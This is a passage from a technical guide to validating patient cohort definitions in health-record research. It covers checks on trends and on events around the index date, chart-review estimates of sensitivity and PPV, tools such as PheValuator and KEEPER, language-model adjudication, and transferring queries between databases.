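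Rates by calendar year help find codes that cover only part of the study period. American providers switched from the ninth to the tenth version of ICD on 1 October 2015. A query that searched only for the newer codes would find no type 2 diabetes before that date, then many apparently new patients, most of whom had had it for years. Requiring a year of earlier records would not remove these patients, because they have earlier records under the old codes. A query that lacked one common older code would produce a smaller increase in the rate at the same date.

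A jump can have causes other than an error in the query, such as doctors screening more people or a new group of clinics joining the database. If the jump coincides with a coding change, the researcher can list the codes used before and after the change to see which ones appear or vanish.

### Events around the index date

Another summary shows what share of patients had each diagnosis, drug or test in five periods, from a year before the index date to a year after. For a real disease, symptoms and tests should cluster just before or on that date, with treatment on or after it. In the lupus cohort, some patients had started lupus drugs more than a month before their index dates, which suggests that those dates were too late.

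The same numbers can support different readings. Between 30% and 50% of the lupus patients had another lupus diagnosis after entry, which Rao and colleagues find reassuring because they expected follow-up visits. But lupus is lifelong, so one could also ask why at least half had no later diagnosis. Some probably moved to another insurer or clinic, and others may never have had lupus.

Patient characteristics that relate directly to the query's rules tend to be the most informative about errors. In the nine-team experiment, the largest age group was 45 to 64 in every team's cohort, even though most cohorts shared few patients with the master cohort. The biggest differences were in lung disease, asthma and earlier metformin use, where the teams had most often departed from the master version. For the metformin study, earlier drug use would therefore be a better check than average age.

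### Comparing with a second definition

A second definition of the same condition can show what the first one misses. Rao and colleagues compared two definitions of Alzheimer's disease. The simpler one accepted a first diagnosis code. The stricter one generally required supporting evidence, such as a second diagnosis or an Alzheimer's drug, and excluded people with signs of another cause, such as a recent stroke.

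Fewer patients met the stricter definition in every database. The number fell by 19% in a large collection of American health records (from 540,074 to 435,949) and by 81% in the French database (from 3,804 to 718). Of the people who met either definition, only 18% to 45% met both.

Even so, the two American cohorts looked very similar. They were 64% and 63% women, 18% of each had diabetes, and 47% and 44% had high blood pressure. On this evidence, the stricter definition discarded many patients without making the cohort noticeably purer. But average characteristics can reveal little, since fewer than half of all the people in the two cohorts were in both.

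Before entry, the simple cohort had more vascular dementia, which results from poor blood flow to the brain, so the cohort may include people whose dementia is not Alzheimer's. Its members were also more likely to be taking Alzheimer's drugs in the month before entry, which means the simple definition set the entry date too late for some of them.

For the metformin study, a second definition could ignore diagnosis codes and look for a high HbA1c followed by metformin. It would miss people without laboratory results, so it couldn't replace the main query, but it could find people the main query missed. If many of them have the same diabetes code, that code is probably missing from the main query's code set.

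### Tests that a model writes from the study description

A language model can help set the expectations. Girshovitz, Ambus and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Data Pecking*, gave GPT-4o a disease, a country and a description of the database. GPT-4o searched the web for figures such as how common the disease is and which other conditions patients have, found codes for each, and turned the figures into automatic tests. One test checks whether 55% to 70% of people with type 2 diabetes have fatty liver disease.

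| Disease and database | Tests | Failed | Failed with a correct expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes, All of Us | 60 | 54 | 34 |
| Chronic kidney disease, All of Us | 67 | 65 | 40 |
| High blood pressure, SyntheticMass | 73 | 71 | 43 |
| Heart failure, MIMIC-III | 55 | 51 | 20 |

The last column gives the "20–43" data issues per cohort that the study reports. "Data issues" is a generous description, because a failed test is weak evidence of a problem in the data when nearly every test fails. Tests with a correct expected value failed 137 times out of 141, and tests whose expected value was wrong, imprecise or irrelevant failed 100 times out of 110.

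Girshovitz and colleagues do not sort the issues into data faults and errors of specification, but their explanations and sample report allow a partial sorting:

| Result | Likely cause | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| 59.9% of people in All of Us are women, against an expected 50.8% | The project recruits volunteers and seeks out groups that research has neglected | A true feature of the data |
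| Heart failure tests failed in MIMIC-III | The tests used codes with dots (such as 428.0), and the database stores them without dots (4280) | Specification error in the tests |
| 13.4% for men with diabetes, against an expected 51% | The first figure appears to be the share of men who have diabetes, and the second the share of people with diabetes who are men | Specification error in the test |
| No high blood pressure among people with diabetes, against an expected 70% | Wrong codes in the test, or an incomplete extract of the data | Probably a specification error |
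| 5.9% of people newly diagnosed with diabetes, against an expected 1.4% | Perhaps long-standing cases that look new | Unclear |

None of these is clearly an error in a patient's record. The high blood pressure issues can't be, because the patients in SyntheticMass are simulated. The test for men is itself a silent misspecification.

The diabetes figures also show why a plausible total isn't enough. The share of people with diabetes was 11.8%, close enough to the expected 11.3% to pass its test, but the rate of new cases was four times too high. The group could have suited a study of people with diabetes, but not one of newly diagnosed people.

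A newer model would probably find better reference figures, but the researcher should still open each figure's source and confirm that the test measures the same thing in the same kind of population. If a query returns exactly zero for a common condition, the researcher should usually check the codes before suspecting a problem in the data.

### Agents that checked their own measure

Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues (2026) examined in *DrugTargetWorld* whether AI agents make such checks on their own. They created 20 simulated research databases of 54,000 people each, in which every person had a hidden level of heart disease severity. Nine models had to discover which proteins caused the disease. To do so, they first had to build their own measure of severity from data such as heart scans and health records.

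Each model worked on every database under three budgets for virtual experiments, for a total of 540 attempts. In 349 of them, the agent produced a measure that Margolis and colleagues could compare with the hidden severity. The correlation between the two, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.785 for Claude Opus 5, 0.637 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.502 for Claude Sonnet 5.

Before submitting their measure, some agents tested it against other signs of heart disease, such as deaths, heart attacks or calcium in the arteries. Those attempts had an average correlation of 0.663, compared with 0.402 for the rest. Checking may not have caused the difference, because the comparison combines all nine models, and the stronger models both built better measures and checked them. To separate the effect of checking from the strength of the model, someone would have to give the same model the same databases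 with and without an instruction to check.

Checking could plausibly have helped, because the leading agents used the results to choose between several measures, not only to confirm a final one. The task also differs from defining a cohort, since the agents scored how ill each person was rather than deciding who belonged in a study.

### When the results look right

If a query misses, say, 15% of eligible patients, spread evenly across ages, years and clinics, the proportion of women, the drug histories and the yearly trend all stay the same, and only the rate falls. That fall is hard to notice when rates vary so much between databases. In the database with 1.24 new lupus cases per 1,000 person-years, a query could lose half the patients and still produce a rate of 0.62, within the range of the other seven databases.

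Agreement with published results can be equally uninformative, because a prediction model can reach a similar accuracy on the wrong group of people. *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds cohorts and trains models to predict patients' outcomes. It reports that the predictions are about as accurate as those in earlier studies. One of the three tests used simulated patients, and the accuracy was still in line with earlier work.

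Trying to make the results match expectations creates a different problem. If the lupus researchers had removed everyone over 44 to match the usual age of onset, the age chart would have looked right, but the cohort would have lost genuine cases. Any study of when lupus begins that used this cohort would then have reproduced the researchers' assumption about age. Margolis and colleagues describe a similar risk for their agents. Each simulated database contained a protein that made heart scans look better but increased deaths from heart disease. An agent that adjusted its severity measure to predict deaths could build the protein's effect into the measure and then mistake that effect for evidence about the disease.

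Researchers should therefore look for a cause when a result is unexpected, but change the definition only if they find a specific code or rule that conflicts with the intent statement. If they find none, they should include the unexpected result in the study report. They can also set aside one database, or one comparison such as the second definition, until they have finished revising. Results that didn't influence the revisions are a fairer test of the final query.

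## Measuring sensitivity and positive predictive value on patient records

An unexpected count or rate can be a sign that a query is wrong, but it can't be used to work out how many patients the query wrongly includes or misses. To measure that, someone has to decide whether each patient is a true case. Researchers usually do this by chart review, which is slow and expensive, so they read only a sample of records. The errors they can find depend on where they draw the sample from.

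### Why most reviews measure only PPV

Suppose a database holds 100,000 patients, of whom 10,000 have the condition. A query returns 6,000 people, and 5,700 of them are true cases.

| | True case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned by the query | 5,700 | 300 | 6,000 |
| Left out by the query | 4,300 | 89,700 | 94,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

PPV is 95% (5,700 of 6,000) and sensitivity is 57% (5,700 of 10,000). Clinicians could read all 6,000 returned charts without coming across any of the 4,300 missed patients.

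Reviewers start with the charts the query returned because missed cases are rare among the remaining patients. *A strategy for validation of variables* (Liu, Bustamante and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical example, in which researchers identified 18,000 apparent bladder cancer cases in a database of more than 11 million patients and read 210 of their charts. Even if the query had missed as many cases as it found, 210 random charts from the rest of the database would probably have included none of the missed cases.

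*A Phenotyping Algorithm to Identify People With HIV* shows that definitions with the same PPV can differ widely in sensitivity. Reviewers read 360 charts, including some from patients the queries had left out, and found 166 people with HIV. A definition based on laboratory tests found 93 of them, and one based mainly on diagnosis codes found 149. Neither included anyone without HIV, so both had a PPV of 100%, but their sensitivities were 56% and 90%.

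### Sampling the patients the query left out

To estimate sensitivity, reviewers also need charts from outside the cohort. In *Improving the reliability and scale of case validation*, Ryan, Ostropolets and Schuemie describe a way to choose these without searching the whole database. Researchers write a second, very broad definition that should catch nearly every possible case, along with many people who don't have the condition. For diabetes, it might accept any diabetes code, any diabetes drug or one high HbA1c. Reviewers then read one sample from the cohort and another from the people who meet only the broad definition.

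In the example, suppose 8,000 people outside the cohort meet the broad definition, and 4,200 of them are true cases.

Estimated sensitivity = 5,700 ÷ (5,700 + 4,200) = 57.6%

The estimate is slightly above the true 57% because it leaves out the 100 cases that neither definition finds. Such omissions tend to make a query look more sensitive than it is.

Reviewers would estimate the 5,700 and the 4,200 from samples. The table shows the results they could expect from reviewing 200 charts in each place. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals. The sensitivity estimates also use the sample from the cohort.

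| Where the 200 charts come from | True cases among them | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 6,000 returned patients | 190 | PPV 95% | 91–97% |
| The 8,000 who meet only the broad definition | 105 | Sensitivity 58% | 54–61% |
| All 94,000 patients the query left out | 9 | Sensitivity 57% | 42–72% |

The broad definition makes the estimate much more precise, but the interval of 54–61% assumes that the definition missed nobody. Reviewers could test that by reading another 200 charts from the remaining 86,000 people, which could reveal whether the definition is badly incomplete. They would probably find no cases, but that wouldn't confirm that the definition is good, because the rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 1,290 more missed patients. Sensitivity could then be as low as 51%.

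The two samples also need different weights. Suppose reviewers read 100 charts from patients the query returned and 100 from patients it left out, and find 95 true cases in the first sample and 5 in the second. Without weights, the query appears to have found 95 of the 100 true cases, a sensitivity of 95%. But each chart in the first sample represents 60 patients, and each chart in the second represents 940. The weighted estimate is 5,700 ÷ (5,700 + 4,700), or 55%.

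Liu and colleagues give a formula that applies these weights. It uses the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of left-out patients who are truly non-cases, and *w*, the share of the database that the query returns:

Sensitivity = PPV × *w* ÷ [PPV × *w* + (1 − NPV) × (1 − *w*)]

One study tested a query that sorted 1.8 million colonoscopies into normal and abnormal. The query classed 44.9% as normal, and its PPV and NPV were both 97%, which gives a sensitivity of 96.3%. If a query with the same PPV and NPV returned only 5% of patients, its sensitivity would be 63%. A high NPV is therefore weak evidence that a query finds most cases of an uncommon condition. In the example of 100,000 patients, the NPV is 95.4% although the query misses 43% of the cases.

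Researchers can choose the number of charts in advance. If they expect a PPV of *p* and want the lower end of the interval to be at least *p₀*, Liu and colleagues' formula is:

Charts needed = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* − *p₀*)²

Researchers who expect a PPV of 95% and want a lower limit of 90% need 73 charts, plus another 73 from outside the cohort for the same calculation of NPV. The reviewers shouldn't know which group a chart came from. If the query falls short, researchers can revise it and draw new samples, but each round gives it another chance to pass by luck. Liu and colleagues warn that the stated confidence level no longer holds after two or more rounds. The charts that led to a correction are also a poor test of the corrected query, so researchers need to test it on charts that nobody used to revise it.

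### What the eMERGE results measure

The eMERGE network, whose type 2 diabetes codes Ostropolets compared with PHOEBE's, produced some of the best-known validation results. The network wanted to know whether medical records could identify diseases with high enough positive and negative predictive values for genetic studies (Kho, Pacheco and colleagues, *Electronic Medical Records for Genetic Research*, 2011). By 2013, it had created and validated 13 phenotype definitions (*Validation of electronic medical record-based phenotyping algorithms*, 2013).

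The individual results look excellent. For type 2 diabetes, three sites reviewed 50 to 100 cases and 44 to 50 controls (people the definition had classed as free of the disease). PPV was 98% and NPV was 100%. For abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, *ePhenotyping for Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm* reports a PPV of 92.8% and an NPV of 100%.

These figures don't measure sensitivity, even together, because a definition can class people as neither cases nor controls. The aneurysm definition classed each person as a case, a control or excluded. This suits a genetic study, which needs clear cases and controls and can do without everyone else. But it may also exclude a true case with a confusing record, and that missed case affects neither PPV nor NPV.

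This seems to have happened with type 2 diabetes. The original definition excluded anyone with even one code for type 1 diabetes, which clinicians sometimes enter by mistake. *Development and validation of a trans-ancestry polygenic risk score* reports that later researchers removed that exclusion to improve sensitivity, even though the definition had near-perfect scores. A researcher who copies a definition because of its published PPV may also copy exclusions that don't suit the new study.

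The samples were also often small. For a drug-resistant staph infection, *Performance of an electronic health record-based phenotype algorithm* describes reviews of 50 cases and 50 controls at one site and 25 of each at two others. In *Identifying Opioid Use Disorder in the Emergency Department*, reviewers confirmed 48 of 50 cases for one definition, a PPV of 96%, but the true value could plausibly have been from 86% to 99.5%. For another definition, they confirmed 20 of 25, a PPV of 80% with a plausible range of 59% to 93%.

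Small samples of the patients a query leaves out can be even more misleading. In the example of 100,000 patients, a random sample of 50 charts from the 94,000 left out would contain no missed cases about one time in ten. The reviewers would then report an NPV of 100% for a query that misses 4,300 people.

### Three lists of suicide-attempt codes

*Defining and assessing international classification of disease suicidality phenotypes for genetic studies* (Monson, Colbert and colleagues, 2025) tested three lists of suicide-attempt diagnosis codes against what patients reported when a psychiatric assessment service at Vanderbilt University Medical Center screened them. Of about 11,300 patients with results, 4,271 had reported an attempt. Across the same patients, sensitivity ranged from 30.7% to 56.3% depending on the list. Bennett and colleagues cited these figures when they introduced Phecoder.

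| List | Attempts found | Attempts missed | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1,311 | 2,960 | 30.7% | 70.7% |
| Existing list from a US government agency | 2,035 | 2,236 | 47.7% | 67.7% |
| Broad | 2,403 | 1,868 | 56.3% | 56.7% |

The range arises partly because hand-made lists miss relevant codes, as Bennett and colleagues argue, and partly because the lists had different purposes. The experts left cutting and burning out of the narrow list because people often injure themselves in these ways without wanting to die. The broad list includes those injuries, along with some accidental falls and gunshot wounds. The right list depends on whether the researcher wants only patients with confirmed suicidal intent or anyone who might have attempted suicide.

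Even the broad list missed 44% of the attempts, and adding more codes might not have helped much. In a separate group of 9,151 veterans with severe mental illness, the narrow list found 15.4% of attempts in records from before they joined a research study and 23.5% in records from afterward. The list and the people were the same, so the difference must come from the records. Monson and colleagues suggest that screening during the study led clinicians to record more attempts. Patients may also report attempts that happened decades ago or were treated at another hospital, and no list can find these if nobody entered a code for them.

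Other studies use similar codes, and some support them with PPV alone. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, a clinical trial, cites a PPV of 85% for suicide attempts, although it also searched for attempts by reading records. *Suicide attempt risk in autism*, which covers 2.3 million people, warns that such codes have low sensitivity and undercount attempts. Readers can infer from this warning, but not from a PPV, that the reported rate is probably too low.

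### Estimating the error from predicted probabilities

Many researchers never review charts. According to Ostropolets (2023), *Scalable and interpretable alternative to chart review for phenotype evaluation*, the common alternative is to "do nothing" and borrow a definition from the literature. OHDSI has developed two substitutes for chart review that use only coded data.

PheValuator replaces the reviewer's yes or no with a probability. It works in four steps:

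1. Researchers define a very strict cohort, whose members almost certainly have the disease, and a very broad one that should include nearly everyone who might have it.
2. A statistical model learns to tell the members of the strict cohort from people outside the broad one, using the rest of their records.
3. The model gives each person in a new group a probability of having the disease.
4. The program adds up these probabilities for the people the query returned and the people it left out.

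*Performance evaluation of case definitions of type 1 diabetes*, a study of Japanese insurance claims, explains the last step with four patients. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Patient | Query's answer | Probability of disease | Probability of no disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Returned | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| C | Returned | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | Left out | 0.30 | 0.70 |
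| D | Left out | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The query found 1.70 expected cases (0.95 + 0.75) and missed 0.40 (0.30 + 0.10). Its sensitivity is 1.70 ÷ 2.10, or 81%, and its PPV is 1.70 ÷ 2.00, or 85%. Because PheValuator also counts expected cases among the people the query left out, it can estimate sensitivity without anyone reading a chart.

Errors in the model's probabilities make the estimates wrong. Suppose the query leaves out 1,000 people to whom the model gives a probability of 0.30, and 600 of them have the disease. PheValuator would count 300 missed cases, half the true number. This could easily happen with mild disease, because the model learns what a case looks like from the strict cohort, whose members may be sicker and visit clinics more often. A query that resembles the strict cohort would then score too well.

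### Reading a summary in place of the chart

*Development and evaluation of a scalable alternative to chart review* (Ostropolets, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2022) describes KEEPER, which still relies on a human reviewer but gives them less to read. For each patient, it extracts the coded facts a clinician would use to make the diagnosis, such as symptoms, risk factors, test results, treatments, complications and other possible diagnoses. It sorts these facts into the same categories for every patient and dates each fact relative to the index date.

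One example is a 48-year-old man with suspected end-stage kidney disease. His summary lists stage 5 chronic kidney disease on the index date and at several later visits, a diagnosis of end-stage disease the day after the index date, and earlier anaemia caused by kidney disease. It also lists acute kidney failure, which can be temporary, as another possible diagnosis. The fields for symptoms and laboratory tests are empty, so the reviewer has to decide without a direct measure of kidney function.

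Ryan and colleagues report an experiment at Columbia University with 80 patients, 20 for each of four conditions: type 1 diabetes, appendicitis, chronic lung disease and end-stage kidney disease. Two clinicians first decided whether each patient had the condition, using the full chart and all the coded data. Four other clinicians then judged 40 patients each, once from the chart and once from the KEEPER summary, a week apart.

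| | Full chart | KEEPER summary |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for 20 patients | 67 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Agreement with the settled answers | 86.9% | 88.1% |

Reviewers also agreed with one another more often when they used the summaries. Charts contained some evidence that the summaries lacked, such as a note that a tumour was blocking a patient's airway, but they were so long that reviewers could struggle to find what they needed. In one case, KEEPER displayed a colon cancer diagnosis that offered another explanation for suspected appendicitis, and finding it in the chart took extensive searching.

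The 86.9% figure is a reason for caution about chart review itself. If reviewers give the wrong answer for about one patient in eight, a measured PPV of 95% is less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

A second experiment used insurance claims, so reviewers had no charts to consult. In one set of results, five reviewers judged 20 patients with suspected end-stage kidney disease and all agreed on only 11. One reviewer counted 7 of the 20 as cases and another counted 15, so the same query would have a PPV of 35% or 75% depending on the reviewer.

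Some of this disagreement may come from an incomplete intent statement. Ryan and colleagues describe a hypothetical 90-year-old woman with diagnoses of both stage 4 and stage 5 kidney disease and no mention of dialysis. If the statement doesn't specify whether a stage 5 code is enough, two careful reviewers can give different answers. Reviewers should judge patients against the approved statement, and the researcher should settle any case it doesn't cover.

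### A language model as the judge

A language model can also read the summaries. Schuemie, Ostropolets and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication*. Shoaibi (2026) summarises the evidence in *Phenotype Aphril* as showing that models and human reviewers perform about equally well when judged against the human reviewers' majority view. That majority can be narrow, as it was for the kidney patients.

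Shoaibi also describes an OHDSI exercise from April 2026 that used a model to compare eight definitions of a heart attack. Some accepted any heart attack code, and others required a hospital stay, a second diagnosis or treatment. An AI system had written one of them. The exercise had three stages:

1. The organisers built a broad group of everyone who had at least one heart attack code, or at least two other facts that are highly specific to heart attacks.
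2. KEEPER summarised a sample of 10,000 people from this group, and a language model decided which of them had really had one.
3. The organisers compared each definition with the model's answers to calculate PPV and sensitivity.

At the Columbia reviewers' pace, one person would need about 250 hours to review 10,000 summaries. Anyone can then use the reviewers' answers to score a new definition on the same database without another review. A researcher could correct a query and immediately see how sensitivity and PPV changed.

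The exercise also exposed errors that heart attack codes alone don't reveal. Some patients had a code carried over from an old heart attack, and others had one because doctors were still ruling a heart attack out. The test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, was the most useful one, but it was missing from some records even when the other evidence was strong.

With 10,000 summaries, the confidence intervals are narrow, but they account only for random sampling error. If the model always labels an old heart attack as a new one, a larger sample won't correct that bias.

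### When the judge has the same blind spot

Shoaibi calls the method "non-circular" because it draws on clinical knowledge and the whole patient record. It can still become circular if the codes for the review come from the same source as the codes in the query. OHDSI's KEEPER software can use a language model to draft the code sets that determine which facts appear in a summary. If the same model wrote the query, it could omit the same code from both the query and the code sets.

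In the example of 100,000 patients, suppose 3,000 of the missed cases have only one diabetes code, which both the query and the broad definition omit. The broad group then contains 1,200 missed cases instead of 4,200. The estimated sensitivity rises from 57.6% to 82.6%, although the query is no better.

Adding these patients to the broad group another way, such as by their drugs, doesn't fully solve the problem. KEEPER would not extract the missing code, so the summary might show a diabetes drug but no diagnosis. The judge could then reasonably reject the patient and count the query's omission as correct. PheValuator has a similar weakness. If neither of its starting cohorts uses the code, it may train its model on these patients as examples of people without diabetes.

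The broad group should therefore draw on evidence that the query doesn't use. For the metformin study, that could include high HbA1c readings, visits to diabetes clinics and the word "diabetes" in clinical notes. A person should check the code sets behind the summaries, and clinicians should read some full charts, including those of patients the model rejected. A second model adds less protection than human review, because models make many of the same errors.

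Sometimes the evidence isn't in the record. *The eMERGE Network* warns that a hospital may lack the information to classify a patient who receives most of their care elsewhere. A clinician who reads the chart lacks the same information as the query. Rao and colleagues mention disease registries as another reference standard, but many conditions have no registry. Asking patients, as in the suicide study, can fill some gaps, though people may forget or conceal part of their history.

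Reviewers need a "can't tell" answer for such patients, and the researcher can calculate sensitivity twice, counting none of them as cases and then all of them. Suppose the 200 charts from the broad group contain 105 clear cases and 20 unclear ones. Sensitivity is 57.6% if none of the unclear patients has the disease and 53.3% if they all do.

For each missed case, the reviewer should also note why the query missed it, because the remedy depends on the cause.

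| Why the query missed a true case | What the researcher can do |
|---|---|
| The record has a relevant code that the code set lacks | Add the code and search for similar ones |
| The codes are in the set, but a date, count or exclusion rule removed the patient | Compare the rule with the intent statement |
| The diagnosis appears only in notes or test results | Decide whether to add that evidence to the definition |
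| The record contains no evidence, and another source confirms the disease | Link the other source, or report the likely undercount |

These notes take little extra time, and unlike a sensitivity score alone, they distinguish faults in the query from gaps in the records.

### What the remaining error does to a study

Suppose the query identifies an outcome, such as heart attacks, in people who take a drug and people who don't. The risk that the researcher observes in each group is:

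Observed risk = sensitivity × true risk + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true risk)

The first part is the true cases that the query finds, and the second is the people it wrongly counts. Suppose the true risks are 2% with the drug and 1% without it, so the true risk ratio is 2. The query has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99% in both groups. For 10,000 people in each group:

| | True cases | True cases found | False cases counted | Observed risk |
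|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 200 | 120 | 98 | 2.18% |
| Without the drug | 100 | 60 | 99 | 1.59% |

The observed risk ratio is 2.18 ÷ 1.59, or 1.37. Each group gains nearly the same number of false cases, which pulls the ratio toward 1. With perfect specificity, the observed risks would be 1.2% and 0.6%, and the ratio would still be 2 even though the query misses 40% of the heart attacks.

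For an uncommon outcome, specificity has to be extremely high. The query in the example of 100,000 patients had a specificity of 99.7%. If researchers used a query with that specificity and a sensitivity of 57% to identify these heart attacks, the ratio would be 1.63. The PPV would be 78% among people who take the drug and 63% among the rest, compared with 95% in that example, because true cases are much rarer here.

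This is a good reason to review the returned charts. If clinicians read every apparent heart attack and correctly remove the false ones, the ratio returns to 2, even though they never look for the missed cases. Sensitivity matters more when the finding is an absolute quantity, such as a difference in risk. The researcher would observe a difference of 0.6 percentage points, when the drug is really associated with a difference of 1 percentage point, or one extra heart attack for every 100 people.

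Missed cases also do more harm when the query selects the comparison group. At Vanderbilt, 31% of the patients the narrow suicide list left out had reported an attempt. A study that treated them all as having no history of attempts would understate any difference between the groups. Monson and colleagues suggest using the narrow list to choose cases and the broad list to remove possible cases from the comparison group. That would help only a little in these patients, because 26% of those the broad list left out had also reported an attempt.

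All the calculations for the drug assume that the query makes errors at the same rate in both groups, which often isn't true. If people who take a new drug see their doctors more often, they have more chances to receive a diagnosis. With perfect specificity and a true risk of 1% in both groups, a sensitivity of 80% in the drug group and 60% in the other would produce a risk ratio of 1.33 for a drug that has no effect.

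Ryan and colleagues give three scenarios, all with an observed risk ratio of 0.87 and an overall PPV of 93% or 94%. Each pair of figures lists the treated group first, then the comparison group.

| PPV | Sensitivity | True risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 93%, 94% | 95%, 95% | 0.86 |
| 79%, 93% | 95%, 90% | 0.70 |
| 96%, 93% | 85%, 95% | 1.00 |

The true number of cases in a group is the observed number multiplied by PPV and divided by sensitivity, so the researcher can correct the ratio:

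True ratio = observed ratio × (PPV ÷ sensitivity in the treated group) ÷ (PPV ÷ sensitivity in the comparison group)

In the last scenario, this is 0.87 × (0.96 ÷ 0.85) ÷ (0.93 ÷ 0.95), or 1.00. The drug appears to reduce risk by 13% only because the query misses more cases among the people who take it. A single PPV for the whole cohort could not have shown this.

The correction requires four samples: for each group, one of patients the query returned and one of patients it did not return. If each sample has 200 patients, one reviewer working at the speeds measured at Columbia would need about 45 hours with full charts or 20 hours with KEEPER summaries. Uncertainty in all four samples carries over to the corrected ratio, so the researcher should report a range for it.

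The metformin study has no comparison group, but missed patients could still change its result. Suppose HbA1c falls by 1.2 percentage points among the 57% of patients the query finds and by 0.8 among the 43% it misses. The study would report 1.2, although the average across both groups is about 1.0. Perfect specificity would not prevent this error, because the query would still miss the same patients. Before looking at anyone's response to metformin, the researcher can compare the missed cases in the reviewers' sample from outside the cohort with the patients the query found, using their age, starting HbA1c and other illnesses. If the two groups differ, the cohort's average may not apply to the people the researcher meant to study.

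## Moving the query to another hospital or database

A sensitivity or PPV measured at one hospital describes how the query performs on that hospital's records. The lupus definition from the CohortDiagnostics study had a PPV of 74% in its best database and 24.4% in its worst, although its codes and logic were the same in both. A researcher who sends a tested query to a second hospital therefore can't assume it will select the same kind of patient there.

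### Why an unchanged query selects different people

Most of the differences below still leave a believable number of patients.

| Difference at the new site | Effect on a query for the metformin study | Visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians favour other codes | It misses people whose doctors usually record "diabetes" without a type | No |
| The database lacks hospital, laboratory or pharmacy records | Rules that need those records fail for the patients who lack them | Only if nobody can pass |
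| Records are short | The rule requiring 365 days of earlier records removes most people | Rarely |
| Conversion merged or dropped codes | Some type 1 patients count as type 2, or some type 2 patients disappear | No |
| The laboratory reports HbA1c in another unit | A threshold of 6.5 with no unit admits nearly everyone, and a filter on "%" removes everyone | Usually, unless the site has used both units |
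| The coding system changed | A query with only the older codes misses recent patients | Only if all the records postdate the change |

*Using a data-driven approach for the development and evaluation of phenotype algorithms* lists nine databases used to study lupus. Three of them, from Australia, France and Germany, come mainly from general practice and cover only outpatient visits. In these three, a rule that requires a hospital stay would return no patients, which is easy to notice. A rule that accepts either one hospital stay or two outpatient visits would still return patients, but only those who qualified through outpatient visits.

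Median follow-up was 3.3 years in the Japanese claims database and only 0.5 years in the Australian and German ones. At least half the people in those two databases could therefore never meet the metformin study's rule on earlier records, no matter how long they had actually been patients.

A wrong unit or code is a misspecification, while a missing laboratory result is a gap in the data. In both cases, the query runs and the researcher can't tell from the total who is missing.

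### One query at nine sites

The eMERGE network, which developed the type 2 diabetes definition discussed earlier, has tested what happens when many sites run the same query (Hripcsak, 2019, *Facilitating phenotype transfer using the OMOP common data model in eMERGE*). Sites had previously built their own queries for type 2 diabetes and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from a shared description, code lists and a flow chart. A new definition usually took each site two to three weeks. The researchers then wrote a single OMOP version of each definition and sent it to every site.

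Nine sites took part. Seven of them ran the diabetes query within a day, and the slower sites took between 14 and 144 days, because they had other priorities or had to reload their data. Five sites could compare the patients it selected with those their own earlier query had selected:

| Site | Own query | Shared query | Selected by both | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 42 | 38 | 95% |
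| B | 1,274 | 1,209 | 1,179 | 95% |
| C | 623 | 492 | 242 | 43% |
| D | 1,900 | 753 | 735 | 55% |
| E | 3,958 | 4,727 | 3,139 | 72% |

Agreement = 2 × patients selected by both ÷ (patients selected by one query + patients selected by the other)

At Site C, fewer than half the patients in each group were also in the other, which would be hard to tell from the totals of 623 and 492. For ADHD, agreement at four sites ranged from 79% to 100%.

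The errors were in the old queries, the new ones and the databases. One original query used a different algorithm from the one in the shared description, and another counted only inpatient diagnoses. The shared ADHD query's exclusion codes were too broad. One database conversion had moved only inpatient diagnoses and drugs, and another had lost laboratory tests not linked to a visit. Hripcsak concludes that the data and databases accounted for more of the disagreement than the logic did. Because neither query was a reference standard, even 95% agreement doesn't establish that either one was right.

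The share of patients with type 2 diabetes ranged from 0.3% to 22.4% across the sites. Much of that variation was probably real, since sites differed in their patients' ages and some had recruited people with particular diseases. A surprising rate at a new site is therefore a reason to check who its patients are before changing the query.

In an earlier test, eight sites received the same executable definition of benign prostatic hyperplasia, an enlarged prostate, and six got it to run. Five sites could compare it with their own version, and at three of them more than 90% of the selected cases overlapped. So a shared query can work well at other sites, but a researcher can't tell in advance which ones.

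### How much vocabulary mapping changes a cohort

Converting records to a common vocabulary can merge codes that a researcher wants to keep apart. Hripcsak, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of vocabulary mapping for conditions on phenotype cohorts*, measured how this affects which patients a query selects, using a Columbia University database of more than five million patients. They translated nine eMERGE code sets from ICD-9 into SNOMED and applied them to converted records. For comparison, they used lists of the original ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes that matched the intent of each code set to select patients from the unconverted records.

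For type 2 diabetes, the comparison group had 126,828 people:

| Code set | Wrongly added | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original ICD-9 list on unconverted records | 0 | 1,486 |
| SNOMED set built by hand | 3 | 30 |
| Automatic translation without descendants | 34 | 1,486 |
| Automatic translation with all descendants | 1,317 | 0 |

The hand-built set produced 33 errors, or about 0.03% of the group, and none of the nine hand-built sets had an error rate above 0.26%. Each took between an hour and two days to build. Automatic translation was much less reliable, with errors of up to 10% and one extreme case, rheumatoid arthritis, in which including every descendant added 25,151 people to a true group of 9,793.

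Most of the remaining errors in the hand-built sets came from merged codes. ICD-9 has separate codes for diabetic coma in type 1 and type 2 diabetes, but both map to one SNOMED code, much like the ketoacidosis codes in Ryan's set. OMOP also keeps the original codes, so a query can use those where the distinction matters.

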